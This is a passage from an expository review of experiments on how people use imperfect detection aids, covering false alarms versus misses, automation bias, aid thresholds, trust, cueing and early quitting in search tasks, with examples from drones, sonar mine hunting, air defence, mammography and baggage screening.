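The students accepted 35% of the false alarms but overlooked only 5% of the failures the aid missed. Dixon and colleagues infer that students watched the gauge closely when they expected misses and checked it less carefully when they expected false alarms. A comparison with the contingent cutoff model supports this inference. An alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid multiplied the odds of a failure by only 1.25, and silence from the miss-prone aid divided them by 1.25. An ideal operator as sensitive as the unaided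 students would have accepted about 7% of the false alarms and overlooked about 7% of the failures the aid missed. The students were close to this figure for misses but far above it for false alarms. Either they gave alarms too much weight, which is automation bias, or they read the gauge less well once an alarm had sounded.

After a true alarm, students with the false-alarm-prone aid also took about four times as long to respond as those with the perfect aid. This is the milder form of the cry-wolf effect. Students with the miss-prone aid responded as fast as those with the perfect aid, so misses did not reduce their compliance, as Meyer's theory predicts.

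The researchers measured reliance using the tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The group with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked much worse than the group with the perfect aid, even though silence from either aid was always correct and both groups should have left the gauge alone. Its average error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group, a difference that could be due to chance. (The published text gives 98 for no aid and 131 for the perfect aid but describes the perfect-aid group as the better one, so these two figures were probably swapped.) False alarms therefore seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

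Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Frequent voice alerts may be distracting in themselves. People notice a false alarm at once but may learn of a miss only at the end of the trial, if at all, so false alarms may do more to convince them that the aid is generally unreliable. Or students may have looked at the gauge early so they were ready to judge the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubt this last explanation because decisions took longer with this aid. But the aid raised an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, so a student who watched the gauge during the silence may well have been preparing for an almost certain alarm rather than doubting the silence.

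The groups were small, with eight students each, and the miss-prone group fell to seven after the researchers dropped one whose tracking was unusually poor. The aids' settings were also extreme, with one raising an alarm on 80% of the trials with no failure and the other missing 80% of the failures. With the usual correction for perfect scores, bias c is about −1.5 for the first aid and +1.5 for the second, compared with −0.29 for setting B. Both aids had a d' of about 1.4, less than half that of the unaided students, who had little to gain from either.

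However, 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were true, whereas only 6% of setting A's would be at a prevalence of 1%. An operator in such a search would get alarms less often than these students did, but a far larger share of those alarms would be false. An experiment with failures in half its trials can't show whether it matters more how often alarms interrupt people or how often they are false.

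### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

Researchers disagree about how general this asymmetry is, and sometimes about what a single experiment found. In an earlier drone study by Dixon and Wickens, each imperfect aid made either five extra false alarms or five extra misses. Schuler describes the effects of the two kinds of error in that study as relatively independent, as Meyer's theory predicts. Dixon and colleagues see weak evidence in the same data that false alarms affected both compliance and reliance. They also cite a later study in which the unreliable aid helped with the harder task of searching for targets. In that study, false alarms disrupted the pilots' other work at least as much as misses did.

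Aids that make only one kind of error may exaggerate the asymmetry, because one of their two verdicts is always right, but it has also appeared with aids that make both kinds. In one experiment, 60 students searched blurred pictures for the digit 3, with a red or green verdict before each picture and feedback after it. When 75% of the "target" verdicts were right, students gave almost no weight to the "no target" verdicts, although 90% of those were right. When 95% of the "target" verdicts were right, students did rely on the "no target" verdicts, although these were no more accurate. Raising the accuracy of the "no target" verdicts from 75% to 95% made no clear difference to compliance, but with 15 students in a group, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

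These students had no second task for alarms to interrupt, and they saw the aid's misses as plainly as its false alarms. Rice and McCarley's proposal that false alarms stand out more therefore does not easily explain the result. Another possibility is that people are reluctant to trust silence at all, because overlooking something usually matters more than checking unnecessarily, and that any sign of unreliability makes them check.

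In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer tested this by changing how serious the task seemed. Their 72 students saw similar pictures for one second each and could give up 2 points for another three-second look. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. The researchers told some students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same for everyone.

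In the cancer version, students with a false-alarm-prone aid often took a second look after either verdict, while those with a miss-prone aid did so mainly after "no target". In the tissue version, students with the false-alarm-prone aid checked much less, and about equally after both verdicts. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as evidence that perceived risk brings out the asymmetry. But each combination of aid and instructions had only about twelve students, and the statistical test for the full pattern was not significant. The clearer result is that people rechecked "no target" verdicts more often overall, even with a neutral aid whose two verdicts were equally accurate.

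Wickens and Colcombe found a benefit from false alarms when they lowered a threshold by a more realistic amount. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching a display of nearby aircraft. An aid warned them when it predicted that an aircraft would come within 3 miles. In the first experiment, the aid made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. In the second, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots had a d' of 1.89 in the first experiment and 3.38 in the second, and their tracking was also better in the second.

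This gain is much larger than the aid can account for, since the aid's own d' rose only from 1.33 to about 1.5. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid responded later, when a conflict was easier to judge. But average response times did not differ reliably, and they concede that the improvement remains largely unexplained. Each experiment used a different group of twelve pilots, so some of the improvement may be a difference between the groups. The compliance results are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, compliance fell as false alarms increased, but in the analysis of responses to true alarms, it rose with simple on-off alerts. Wickens and Colcombe recommend a low threshold but warn against setting it much lower than theirs, because about 70% of their aid's alarms were still true.

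Two other studies give the asymmetry little support. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, had people screen simulated baggage with a miss-prone or a false-alarm-prone aid, and used points to encourage them to be liberal, conservative or neutral. People reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, but false alarms and misses showed no general difference in their effects on speed or accuracy. Schuler tested five aids, each with 25 people who did a tracking task and could check the images for threats. They adjusted their response to alarms according to the PPV and their response to silence according to the NPV, as Meyer's theory predicts.

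Schuler also pooled results from earlier experiments. The share of alarms that people accepted without checking rose by about 7 points for each 10-point rise in PPV, and the share of silences they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points for each 10-point rise in NPV. Their checking seemed, if anything, more sensitive to misses than to false alarms, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

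Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the experiments were designed. False alarms did the most harm when people were busy with something else and checking took effort, as with Dixon and colleagues' arithmetic gauge or the drone's gauges during a target inspection. In the quiet periods of the drone experiment, pilots in every group found all the failures. The aids' error rates also differed, since Dixon and colleagues compared two extreme aids, while Wickens and Colcombe compared a moderately liberal aid with a neutral one. Lowering a threshold may help at first and do harm only when false alarms become very common.

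In a real search, every false alarm appears on the screen, but the operator may never hear of an overlooked target. None of these experiments reproduces this lack of feedback on misses. Participants usually found out soon afterwards what they had overlooked. Misses may therefore reduce reliance on the aid less in the field than in the laboratory, even where the operator has good reason to keep looking.

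### Why people judge some misses more harshly

People don't regard all misses alike, though experiments on compliance and reliance usually count them that way. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) reports three experiments with 33 participants each. Participants saw image sequences of people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected, and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

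In the first experiment, perfect detection earned an average rating of 95. Missing someone who was hard to see lowered it to 66, and missing someone in plain view lowered it to 54. Where the person stood mattered more than how visible they were. When the missed person was hard to see, the average rating was 36 if they were on the tracks close to the train and 82 if they were far away and off the tracks. Participants made this distinction even though they had been told that the AI could only detect people, not judge danger.

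In the second experiment, participants gave false alarms a rating of 79 and misses 65. Much of this gap came from missed people on the tracks. Away from the tracks, participants rated misses below false alarms only when the person or object was close to the train. The third experiment combined the two errors. A false alarm alone had lowered the rating by 16 points, but adding one to a miss lowered it by only 6 more.

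Müller's participants rated the AI but did not work with it, so their ratings don't show how they would have responded to its next alarm. Müller cites earlier evidence that people distrust a detector that fails on images they find easy. An operator who learns that an aid missed a mine may therefore lose more trust in its silence if the mine was obvious than if it was half-buried. Raising the threshold makes the aid miss the lowest-scoring targets first, and these are not necessarily the ones that people find hardest.

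### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

Researchers often cite a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which estimated that an aid does more harm than good if it is right less than about 70% of the time. As Schuler describes it, they took 35 data points from 20 studies, compared people's performance with and without an aid, and related the difference to the aid's reliability. The benefit disappeared at about 70%. Reliability explained only 41% of the variation in the results.

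Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid, at 60%, fits the estimate well. But the drone experiment shows that the estimate can't be a fixed limit, because whether an aid helped depended on how busy the pilots were. In quiet periods, pilots with either of the 60% aids found every failure and responded in about 3 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for pilots with no aid. In busy periods, pilots with either aid found far fewer failures than pilots with no aid.

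The percentage also depends on how researchers count. In the drone experiment, the 60% came from comparing four errors with ten failures, which leaves out the time when the aid was correctly silent. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the percentage was the share of correct verdicts when half the trials contained a failure. Suppose only 1% of images contain a target. An aid with a d' of 2 and a threshold low enough to catch 95% of targets would flag about 36% of the images without a target. It would be right on only 64% of all images, which is below the supposed limit, but it might still be the best choice where a miss has very serious consequences.

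Whether an aid helps also depends on the operator's own skill. Dixon and colleagues' students were far more sensitive than their aids, but someone who finds a task very hard could gain from an aid that is right 65% of the time. An ideal operator would never do worse with an aid, because they could always ignore it. The break-even point therefore reflects how people use aids. Wickens and Colcombe put it at around 75% and add that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

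People can also respond very differently to the same aid. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students do a tracking task while checking four photographs for a human figure. The students could see only one of the two displays at a time. The aid was right on 80 of 100 trials, with 70% of its alarms and 84% of its silences correct. Over the session, the students went from accepting an average of 29% of alarms without checking to accepting 54%. But by the last quarter, 16 students accepted more than nine in ten alarms unchecked and 15 accepted fewer than one in ten, so the average described few of them. More students came to trust silence than alarms. Twenty almost always accepted silence unchecked, and six almost never did.

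The students' detection scores stayed about the same throughout, while their tracking scores rose from 156 to 202 as they spent more time on that task. Practice may explain part of the rise, and Schuler and Yang had no unaided group, so they could not measure how much the aid contributed. But if an aid lets operators give more attention to their other work, a test based only on the targets they find will underestimate the aid's value.

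## How the aid's setting shifts how readily the operator says "target"

Most of the experiments on false alarms and misses gave each person a single aid. To see how an operator's criterion moves when the threshold changes, researchers need to test the same person with both settings of one aid. Knocton and colleagues did this with the sonar aid that supplied settings A and B of the running example. They gave participants no feedback after the practice images, so nobody learned whether they had found a mine or missed one, which is closer to real mine hunting than most laboratory tasks are.

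### Seventy students, two settings

Seventy students at Dalhousie University in Canada played the role of a naval commander about to sail through uncharted waters. They searched sonar images of the seabed for artificial mines, which the researchers had inserted with noise and shadows to match the surroundings. Students clicked on the spot where they saw a mine, or on a box labelled "NO MINE". A click counted as a hit only if it fell inside a small square around the mine. In the aided blocks, a rectangle marked any object the aid had flagged.

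After practice, each student judged two blocks of 50 images alone and two blocks of 100 with the aid, one at each setting. The order of the two settings varied between students.

All the students knew that the aid made mistakes and that its false-alarm rate could change. Before each aided block, the experimenters told one group whether the rate was high or low and gave the figure. The other group had to work out the rate from the aid's flags.

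| | Setting A (12% false alarms) | Setting B (24% false alarms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias of students who did not know the rate | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Bias of students who knew the rate | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Correct answers, all students | 81% | 82% |

A lower bias value means students were readier to report a mine. Those who did not know the rate became readier to report one at the liberal setting, so their criterion moved in the same direction as the aid's threshold. Those who knew the rate shifted by only 0.03, which could be due to chance. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

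The size of the shift is hard to judge because the published scale is unclear. The paper gives the formula for c, where 0 is neutral, but labels the measure β, the usual symbol for a likelihood ratio, where 1 is neutral. If the values are c, students who were right on 81% of images at setting A would have found only about 63% of the mines and wrongly reported about one harmless image in 200. Their aid wrongly flagged about one harmless image in eight, so these novices would have had to reject almost all of its false alarms. If the values are likelihood ratios, the students would have been close to neutral at both settings, which is easier to believe.

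The uninformed students' criterion shifted much less than the aid's. Between the two settings, the aid's c fell by 0.49, while the students' c fell by 0.11 if the published values are c, or by roughly 0.06 if they are likelihood ratios.

### Was the shift a mistake?

Knocton and colleagues suggest that the uninformed students may have shown automation bias, because they mirrored the aid although mines were no more common than before. But the two-criteria model predicts that even an ideal operator would shift slightly in the same direction. Between A and B, an ideal operator's c would fall by about 0.11 with a d' of 1.5 and by about 0.05 with a d' of 2.

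The uninformed students' shift was about the same size, so it is not evidence that they gave the aid too much weight. Knocton and colleagues report bias only for each block as a whole, so their results can't show how often students went along with the aid when it flagged a target or when it didn't.

They suggest that the informed students paid more attention to the flags, and were more cautious about them, at the liberal setting. The wording of the instructions may also explain the result. As printed, the script for the liberal setting described the device's "sensitivity" as high, but said that there would be a false alarm on 24% of the trials and that the system might detect *fewer* mines. In fact, the aid detected more mines at that setting and raised false alarms on only 12% of all trials. The 24% applied only to the harmless images, which were half the total.

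The word "fewer" may be a misprint in the published script. If the experimenters did say it, the informed students had good reason to discount flags at the liberal setting, and their steadier bias was partly a response to wrong information. Either way, knowing the rate did not make students reliably better at finding mines or more confident that they could.

### What the aid was worth to these novices

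Students were right on 70% of images in their first unaided block and 84% in the later one, so they were still learning the task when the main experiment began. With the aid, they were right on 81% at setting A and 82% at setting B. Compared with the later unaided block, sensitivity was reliably lower only at setting B.

On this evidence, the aid did not help students who had practised. Comparing the aided blocks only with the first unaided block would have suggested that the aid produced a gain of 11 or 12 points, all of which could be due to practice.

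The aid could have helped, because it was about as accurate as a practised student. Under the two-criteria model, an ideal operator who was right on 84% of images without the aid would be right on about 90% with it, at either setting, if the operator's and the aid's errors were independent. The students fell 8 or 9 points short of that, whereas their accuracy differed by only 1 point between the two settings.

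Lack of practice probably does not explain the poor result at setting B. The experimenters told students that the aid was being recalibrated during the second unaided block, so this block probably came between the two aided ones. If so, about half the students used setting B in the later aided block, when they had had more practice. Fatigue is harder to rule out, because the aided blocks were twice as long as the unaided ones.

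Students were also less confident in their own ability after using setting B than after the later unaided block. Knocton and colleagues suggest that the students may have relied on the aid instead of looking closely. This could explain their lower sensitivity, but the experiment did not measure how closely they inspected the images.

Trained sonar operators might do better than these students. Knocton and colleagues expect them to recognise the aid's errors quickly, whereas a novice can easily mistake a false alarm for a hit. An operator who can tell the two apart still gains the extra detections from a liberal setting but is misled by fewer false alarms. Such an operator may also need the aid less, though, so a navy can't infer from the students' results whether the aid would help its own crews.

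### Trust does not follow the setting

The students who knew the aid's false-alarm rate reported more trust in it than those who did not. Neither group's trust differed reliably between the two settings, although the liberal setting raised twice as many false alarms. The setting did change what the uninformed students did, which makes it hard to choose a threshold by asking users which setting they trust.

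A later mine-detection experiment at the same university tested whether a second adviser would make a difference. Fifty students judged 340 sonar images. For each image, they gave a first answer, saw advice from an aid and from a human "co-commander", and then gave a final answer. The co-commander was a member of the research team whose advice had been programmed in advance.

For one group, the aid raised a false alarm on 25% of the images and missed a mine on 5.6%. For the other group, these percentages were reversed. The co-commander's error rate was 13.5% for each kind of error. The students did not know any of these figures and received no feedback after practice.

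Trust in the aid fell over the session but did not differ reliably between the groups. Students with the miss-prone aid trusted the co-commander more than students with the false-alarm-prone aid did, although the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). They also grew more confident in their own ability during the session, while the other group did not.

One explanation is that students with the miss-prone aid sometimes spotted a mine the aid had left unmarked, or saw the co-commander mark it, and credited themselves or the co-commander. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid may have taken many of its false alarms for real mines. They could also excuse the errors they did notice, because the experimenters had told them the aid marked objects with mine-like features. The researchers saved the data on whose advice students followed for a separate publication, so these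 results cover only what students said about their advisers.

Performance can also change a lot while trust changes little. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 civilians to click on every tank in a series of computer-generated grassland scenes. The aid placed a tank icon over the objects it had identified. For one group it left some tanks unmarked, and for the other it put icons over some houses. The share of correctly marked objects ranged from 25% to 100%, and participants rated their trust after working at each level.

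False icons hurt performance more than missing ones did. This supports the view that false alarms are worse than misses, at least when marks appear directly on the scene. Errors also did more harm when the objects were far away and hard to see. The type of error affected trust and reported workload less than it affected performance, and Monfort and colleagues infer that soldiers might not notice how much an aid's errors affect them.

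### How accurate an aid must be before users want it

Users may reject an aid before its threshold can affect their decisions. *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, an older experiment, tried to find out what users would accept before anyone built the system. Participants used an emulation of a proposed target-recognition aid and rated its tactical value, while the researchers varied how many targets it detected and how many false alarms it raised.

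Over two experiments, participants rated the aid as having obvious tactical value only when it detected at least 70% of targets and raised no more than one false alarm per 6 square degrees of view (0.167 per square degree). At that limit, a view 30 degrees wide and 4 degrees high, which covers about 120 square degrees, could contain 20 false alarms.

Users wanted the aid to meet both limits at once, so changing the threshold may not be enough to make them value it. If an aid detects 60% of targets, engineers can lower its threshold until it detects 70%, but its false alarms may then exceed the limit. If no point on the aid's ROC curve meets both limits, these users would not have valued it at any threshold.

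A rating of tactical value is still an opinion, so an aid could meet both limits and not help its users find targets, as with Knocton and colleagues' aid for practised students, or fall short of them and still help. The limits are more useful for predicting whether crews will switch the aid on than for choosing the threshold at which they will find the most targets.

### Do trained users resist wrong advice?

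The mine hunters in these experiments were students with no military training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. They took the public sample from an earlier survey in nine countries, keeping only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice trials with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Five were fairly easy, but in the other five, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not verify the answer.

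Participants gave a first answer. On about eight trials in nine, they then received advice, which they could accept or reject. On the rest, the first answer stood. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and they chose at random whether the advice was right.

On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did, in 3.9% of trials compared with 9.0%. These percentages seem to include trials on which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

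In the practice trials, the cadets were right on 77% of aircraft and the public on 52%, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is only guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer, so switching to wrong advice need not be a sign of automation bias. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups, but five trials measure a person's skill only roughly.

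The finding on correct advice is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and they conclude that the cadets' training had not made them more willing to accept good advice. They say they limited this analysis to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials suggests otherwise. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets judging five easy aircraft each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to count cadets as having rejected correct advice when they were right at first and kept their answer after the AI agreed.

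The description of the adviser affected the cadets more than the public. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to either group. These rates are uncertain, because the paper gives overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in its text, but 14% and 23% in its tables.

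Military training is only one possible reason for the cadets' advantage. They knew more about AI and were more likely to have studied science or engineering, and the researchers surveyed them in 2025, three years after the public. The cadets also volunteered from a required course and earned a small bonus for taking part. They were future officers rather than experienced operators. The experiment could detect only errors of commission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer, so it does not show whether the cadets would have searched more carefully than the public when an aid gave no advice.

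### Air-defence crews and their instructions

Experienced crews have made serious errors in both directions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. Both can identify a threat and fire without human input, or leave these decisions to the crew.

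Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to approve the engagement, and an operator made an error of commission by confirming a wrong identification.

The CSET report attributes much of this to the Army's own choices. Official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because crews had very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics also faulted the training for drilling crews in routines instead of teaching them to exercise judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. A Defense Science Board review blamed a series of human and technical failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission,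 so overtrust was only part of the cause.

The Navy put more weight on human decisions. Several sailors helped identify each aircraft, and they were taught that parts of the system could fail. But in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as a descending military aircraft.

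The crew may not have distrusted AEGIS. According to the CSET report, they did not seem to recognise the information, whereas the West Point paper describes them as rejecting it. Telling a crew to trust the system more would help only if they had understood its output and dismissed it. If they misread it under stress, a clearer display would be more useful.

A military can also set its operators' criterion by order. Under a 1991 Navy training manual, crews who were short of time were to assume that an unknown aircraft was an enemy if it did not return the correct identification signal. The danger of letting an attacker through justifies this very liberal criterion, which applies however carefully engineers have set the machine's threshold.

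Disasters like these show that trained crews can make both kinds of error, but not how often, because the cases leave out the engagements that went well. They also don't show what would have happened at another threshold. Patriot's modes change who acts on an identification, but not how much evidence the system needs to make one. The West Point experiment did not vary a threshold either, since its AI adviser just labeled each aircraft friendly or hostile.

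Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) varied an aid's reliability, though not its threshold. They asked 12 expert image analysts to find targets in radar images while the aid marked possible ones. The analysts found more targets but also reported more false ones when the marks were more reliable, and both rates fell when the marks were less reliable. Setter and colleagues conclude that reliability changed the analysts' criterion for reporting a target, not their ability to tell targets from clutter.

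With a more reliable aid, these experts became readier to report targets in general, whereas an ideal operator would usually have made fewer errors of both kinds. Their expertise did not protect them from shifting their criterion. The study had only 12 analysts, so the result needs repeating. Raising the aid's threshold will make it flag fewer objects, but if the result holds in that case, analysts may accept a larger share of the remaining false alarms because the flags have become more trustworthy. False reports would then fall by less than expected from the aid's own figures.

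## How marks on the image change where people look and when they stop

An operator can apply a criterion only to objects they have looked at. In a large or cluttered image, they may miss a target because they never look at it or stop searching too soon. A cue affects both where they look and when they stop, and a cue in the wrong place can make them miss a target they would have found without the cue.

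### Where to look, what it is and when to stop

A person searching an image repeats three steps. They choose an object to look at, decide whether it is a target and, if it isn't, decide whether to keep looking. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give a standard formula for how long this takes when the person checks objects one at a time until the target turns up:

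search time = a + nT ÷ 2

Here n is the number of objects, T is the time to reject one, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by 2 because people check, on average, half the objects before they find the target. In an earlier experiment with 32 objects, a was about 4.6 seconds and T about 0.29 seconds, which gives a search time of about 9 seconds.

A cue on the target nearly eliminates the first step. The person checks only one object, so the time falls to a + T, or about 5 seconds. At the second step, the cue is evidence that the object is a target, so the person may look less carefully before accepting it.

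The third step matters most when the cue is wrong. Checking every object takes nT, about twice as long as the checking in an average successful search. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, note that people remember poorly where they have already looked and can rarely manage a complete search. A cue can make them give up even earlier.

### Unmarked targets, false cues and miscues

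An aid that marks locations can make three kinds of error:

- It leaves a target unmarked.
- It marks something in an image that contains no target. This is a false cue.
- It marks a harmless object in an image whose real target is somewhere else. This is a miscue.

A miscue combines a miss and a false alarm in one image. Scoring an aid only by whether it flagged the image counts a miscue as a hit, so a good hit rate may include miscues.

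If the aid's misses and false alarms are independent, the share of target images with a miscue is (1 − H) × F. That is 22% × 12%, or 2.6%, at setting A, and 10% × 24%, or 2.4%, at the more liberal setting B. Although B raises twice as many false alarms, it produces no more miscues.

### Early quitting

Moher and colleagues tested what people do after a mark turns out to be wrong. They analysed data from 163 people, most recruited online, who searched for a letter T among rotated Ls. Each image had 12 letters on a cloudy background that imitated breast tissue, and one image in three contained a T. Participants judged 300 images without feedback.

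One group saw no marks. The other two saw a red circle around one letter in every image with a target and in half the images without one. When there was a target, the circle was on it 75% of the time in the highly predictive condition and 25% of the time in the weakly predictive condition. Participants knew only that the circles were sometimes wrong.

| | No circles | Weakly predictive | Highly predictive |
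| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets found, all images | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Targets found when circled | – | 84% | 89% |
| Targets found when the circle was elsewhere | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "absent" correctly, with a circle | – | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Time to answer "absent" correctly, without a circle | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

The highly predictive circles helped overall, but when they marked the wrong letter, participants found only 42% of the targets, compared with 63% for people who had no circles. They also gave up sooner when there was no target. The weakly predictive circles had neither effect, although participants still found circled targets faster than people without circles did.

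Most of the time saved came from a general habit of searching less. Participants in the highly predictive group answered "absent" almost a second sooner than the others even when there was no circle, and a false cue shortened their response by only another quarter of a second. They learned this habit quickly. In an exploratory analysis of the first 30 images, the highly predictive group already missed more targets when the circle was in the wrong place.

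Quitting early was partly reasonable. Once participants in the highly predictive group had seen that the circled letter was not a T, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20%. It was 43% in the weakly predictive group, and the chance of a T was 33% for participants who saw no circles. Participants' own estimates averaged 23% and 37% in the two groups with circles, so they had a fair idea of how likely a T still was. (Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but these are shares of all images with a circle, including those in which the circle marked the T.) A one-in-five chance of a target gives an online participant little reason to spend more time searching, but it gives a radiologist a very strong reason.

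### Does a liberal threshold make people miss more?

If false marks make people stop searching, lowering an aid's threshold might cause them to miss targets. Moher and colleagues' experiment does not test this directly, because both groups with circles saw them equally often and only the circles' position differed. These groups also never saw an image that contained a target but had no marks, which is the most common kind of miss at both settings of the running example.

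Their results can still show how large the effect might be. Suppose operators find 89% of marked targets, 42% of targets when the only mark is on something else, and 63% when the image has no mark. The 63% figure comes from the group without circles and is probably too high, because people who had useful circles searched less in general.

| In 100 images with a target | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
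| Targets marked, and found by the operator | 78, of which 69.4 | 90, of which 80.1 |
| Miscues, and targets found despite them | 2.6, of which 1.1 | 2.4, of which 1.0 |
| No mark at all, and targets found | 19.4, of which 12.2 | 7.6, of which 4.8 |
| Total found | 82.7 | 85.9 |

Under these assumptions, miscues make the operator miss about half a target more per 100 at either setting, and the operator finds about three more targets at the liberal setting. Even if every image at setting B had a false mark, the operator would still find 84. So quitting early after miscues is unlikely to cancel the benefit of a lower threshold, as long as operators accept true marks as readily as before.

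More frequent false marks may lead operators to accept a smaller share of marked targets. If that share fell from 89% to 85%, setting B would lose its advantage. In Moher and colleagues' weakly predictive group, the share was 84%, although the difference from 89% could be due to chance. The larger danger of a liberal threshold is therefore that operators start to reject true marks.

Setter and colleagues found a loss of this size in their radar experiment when the aid was unreliable. When only 33% of its marks were correct, the expert analysts found 52% of the targets, compared with 66% in a matching set of images without marks. When 80% were correct, they found 71%, compared with 58% without marks.

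Setter and colleagues attribute misses of unmarked targets to attentional tunnelling, in which people fail to scan whatever the aid has left unmarked. Their results can't confirm this because they don't separate marked targets from unmarked ones. Analysts also reported fewer false targets with the 33% aid than without it, which fits a stricter criterion for reporting targets at least as well as an incomplete search. The analysts had good reason to doubt the marks, because the researchers had told them how often the marks were right. A lower threshold would also mark more of the targets, unlike a drop in reliability alone.

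### Why an unmarked cancer can be easier to miss

In breast screening, specialists examine X-ray images and decide which women to recall for further tests. Some use computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas with prompts. Its designers intended it to draw attention to signs a specialist might overlook, without causing them to miss a cancer.

In a case study, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, 2009) found that a computer aid reduced errors for some specialists on some cases and increased them for others, even though earlier studies had found that it helped on average or made no difference. Specialists could make more errors with the aid even when they said they distrusted it, so complacency alone does not explain the extra errors.

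Alberdi and colleagues propose three ways a specialist using the aid might miss an unprompted cancer that they would have caught without it. The specialist may search less of the image. They may find a suspicious area and decide to recall the patient, then change their mind because the aid has not marked the area, although the screening procedure forbids this. Or they may adopt a stricter criterion for unprompted signs without noticing. A specialist working alone might recall a woman with a borderline sign to be safe, but with the aid might wait to see whether a prompt appears and not recall her if none does.

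The last two are forms of reliance. With an aid, even an ideal operator finds fewer of the targets the aid has missed than they would alone, but more targets overall. A higher miss rate for unprompted cancers therefore does not by itself show that an aid does harm. In breast screening, though, the procedure tells specialists not to treat the lack of a prompt as a reason against recall. If they followed it and searched as thoroughly as before, they would find unprompted cancers as often as without the aid.

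Alberdi and colleagues also explain how an aid could increase misses among people who do not believe it. Radiologists like to work out why each prompt is there, so more false prompts leave less time and attention for the rest of the image. An operator short of time may then not finish the search, and may even miss targets the aid has marked correctly.

This burden grows quickly when targets are rare. In 10,000 images with 100 targets, moving from setting A to setting B adds 1,200 flags. Checking them at 10 seconds each would take more than three hours. If the operator has no extra time, that leaves less time to search for unmarked targets. Moher and colleagues' participants had up to 20 seconds per image and never saw more than one circle, so their experiment could not show this effect. Alberdi and colleagues present their account as a set of plausible conjectures and don't estimate how often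 each one occurs.

Training operators to be less complacent would do little to reduce overload. Fewer false prompts or more time per image would help more. Less intrusive marks might too, such as soft highlights or cues that appear only on request.

### Targets the aid does not look for

Miscues are a greater problem when the aid searches for only one kind of target. With a lower threshold, an explosives detector may mark more bombs, but it will mark a knife only by accident. In a bag with a knife, every additional false alarm is likely to be a miscue, and there are no additional correct marks to compensate.

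Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 professional airport screeners, 99 of whom they included in the analysis. Screeners had up to 15 seconds to inspect each of 534 realistic colour X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated detector drew a red frame around possible explosives and correctly marked 48 of the 64 bombs. It also raised 32 wrong alarms, which differed between three groups:

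- With the false-alarm-prone detector, all 32 were on harmless bags.
- With the miscue-prone detector, 16 were on bags with a gun and 16 on bags with a knife.
- With the mixed detector, 16 were on harmless bags, 8 on bags with a gun and 8 on bags with a knife.

Screeners' detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower with the miscue-prone and mixed detectors than with the false-alarm-prone one. The effect on guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, was weaker. All three groups found at least 90% of the bombs, and their false-alarm rates did not differ reliably.

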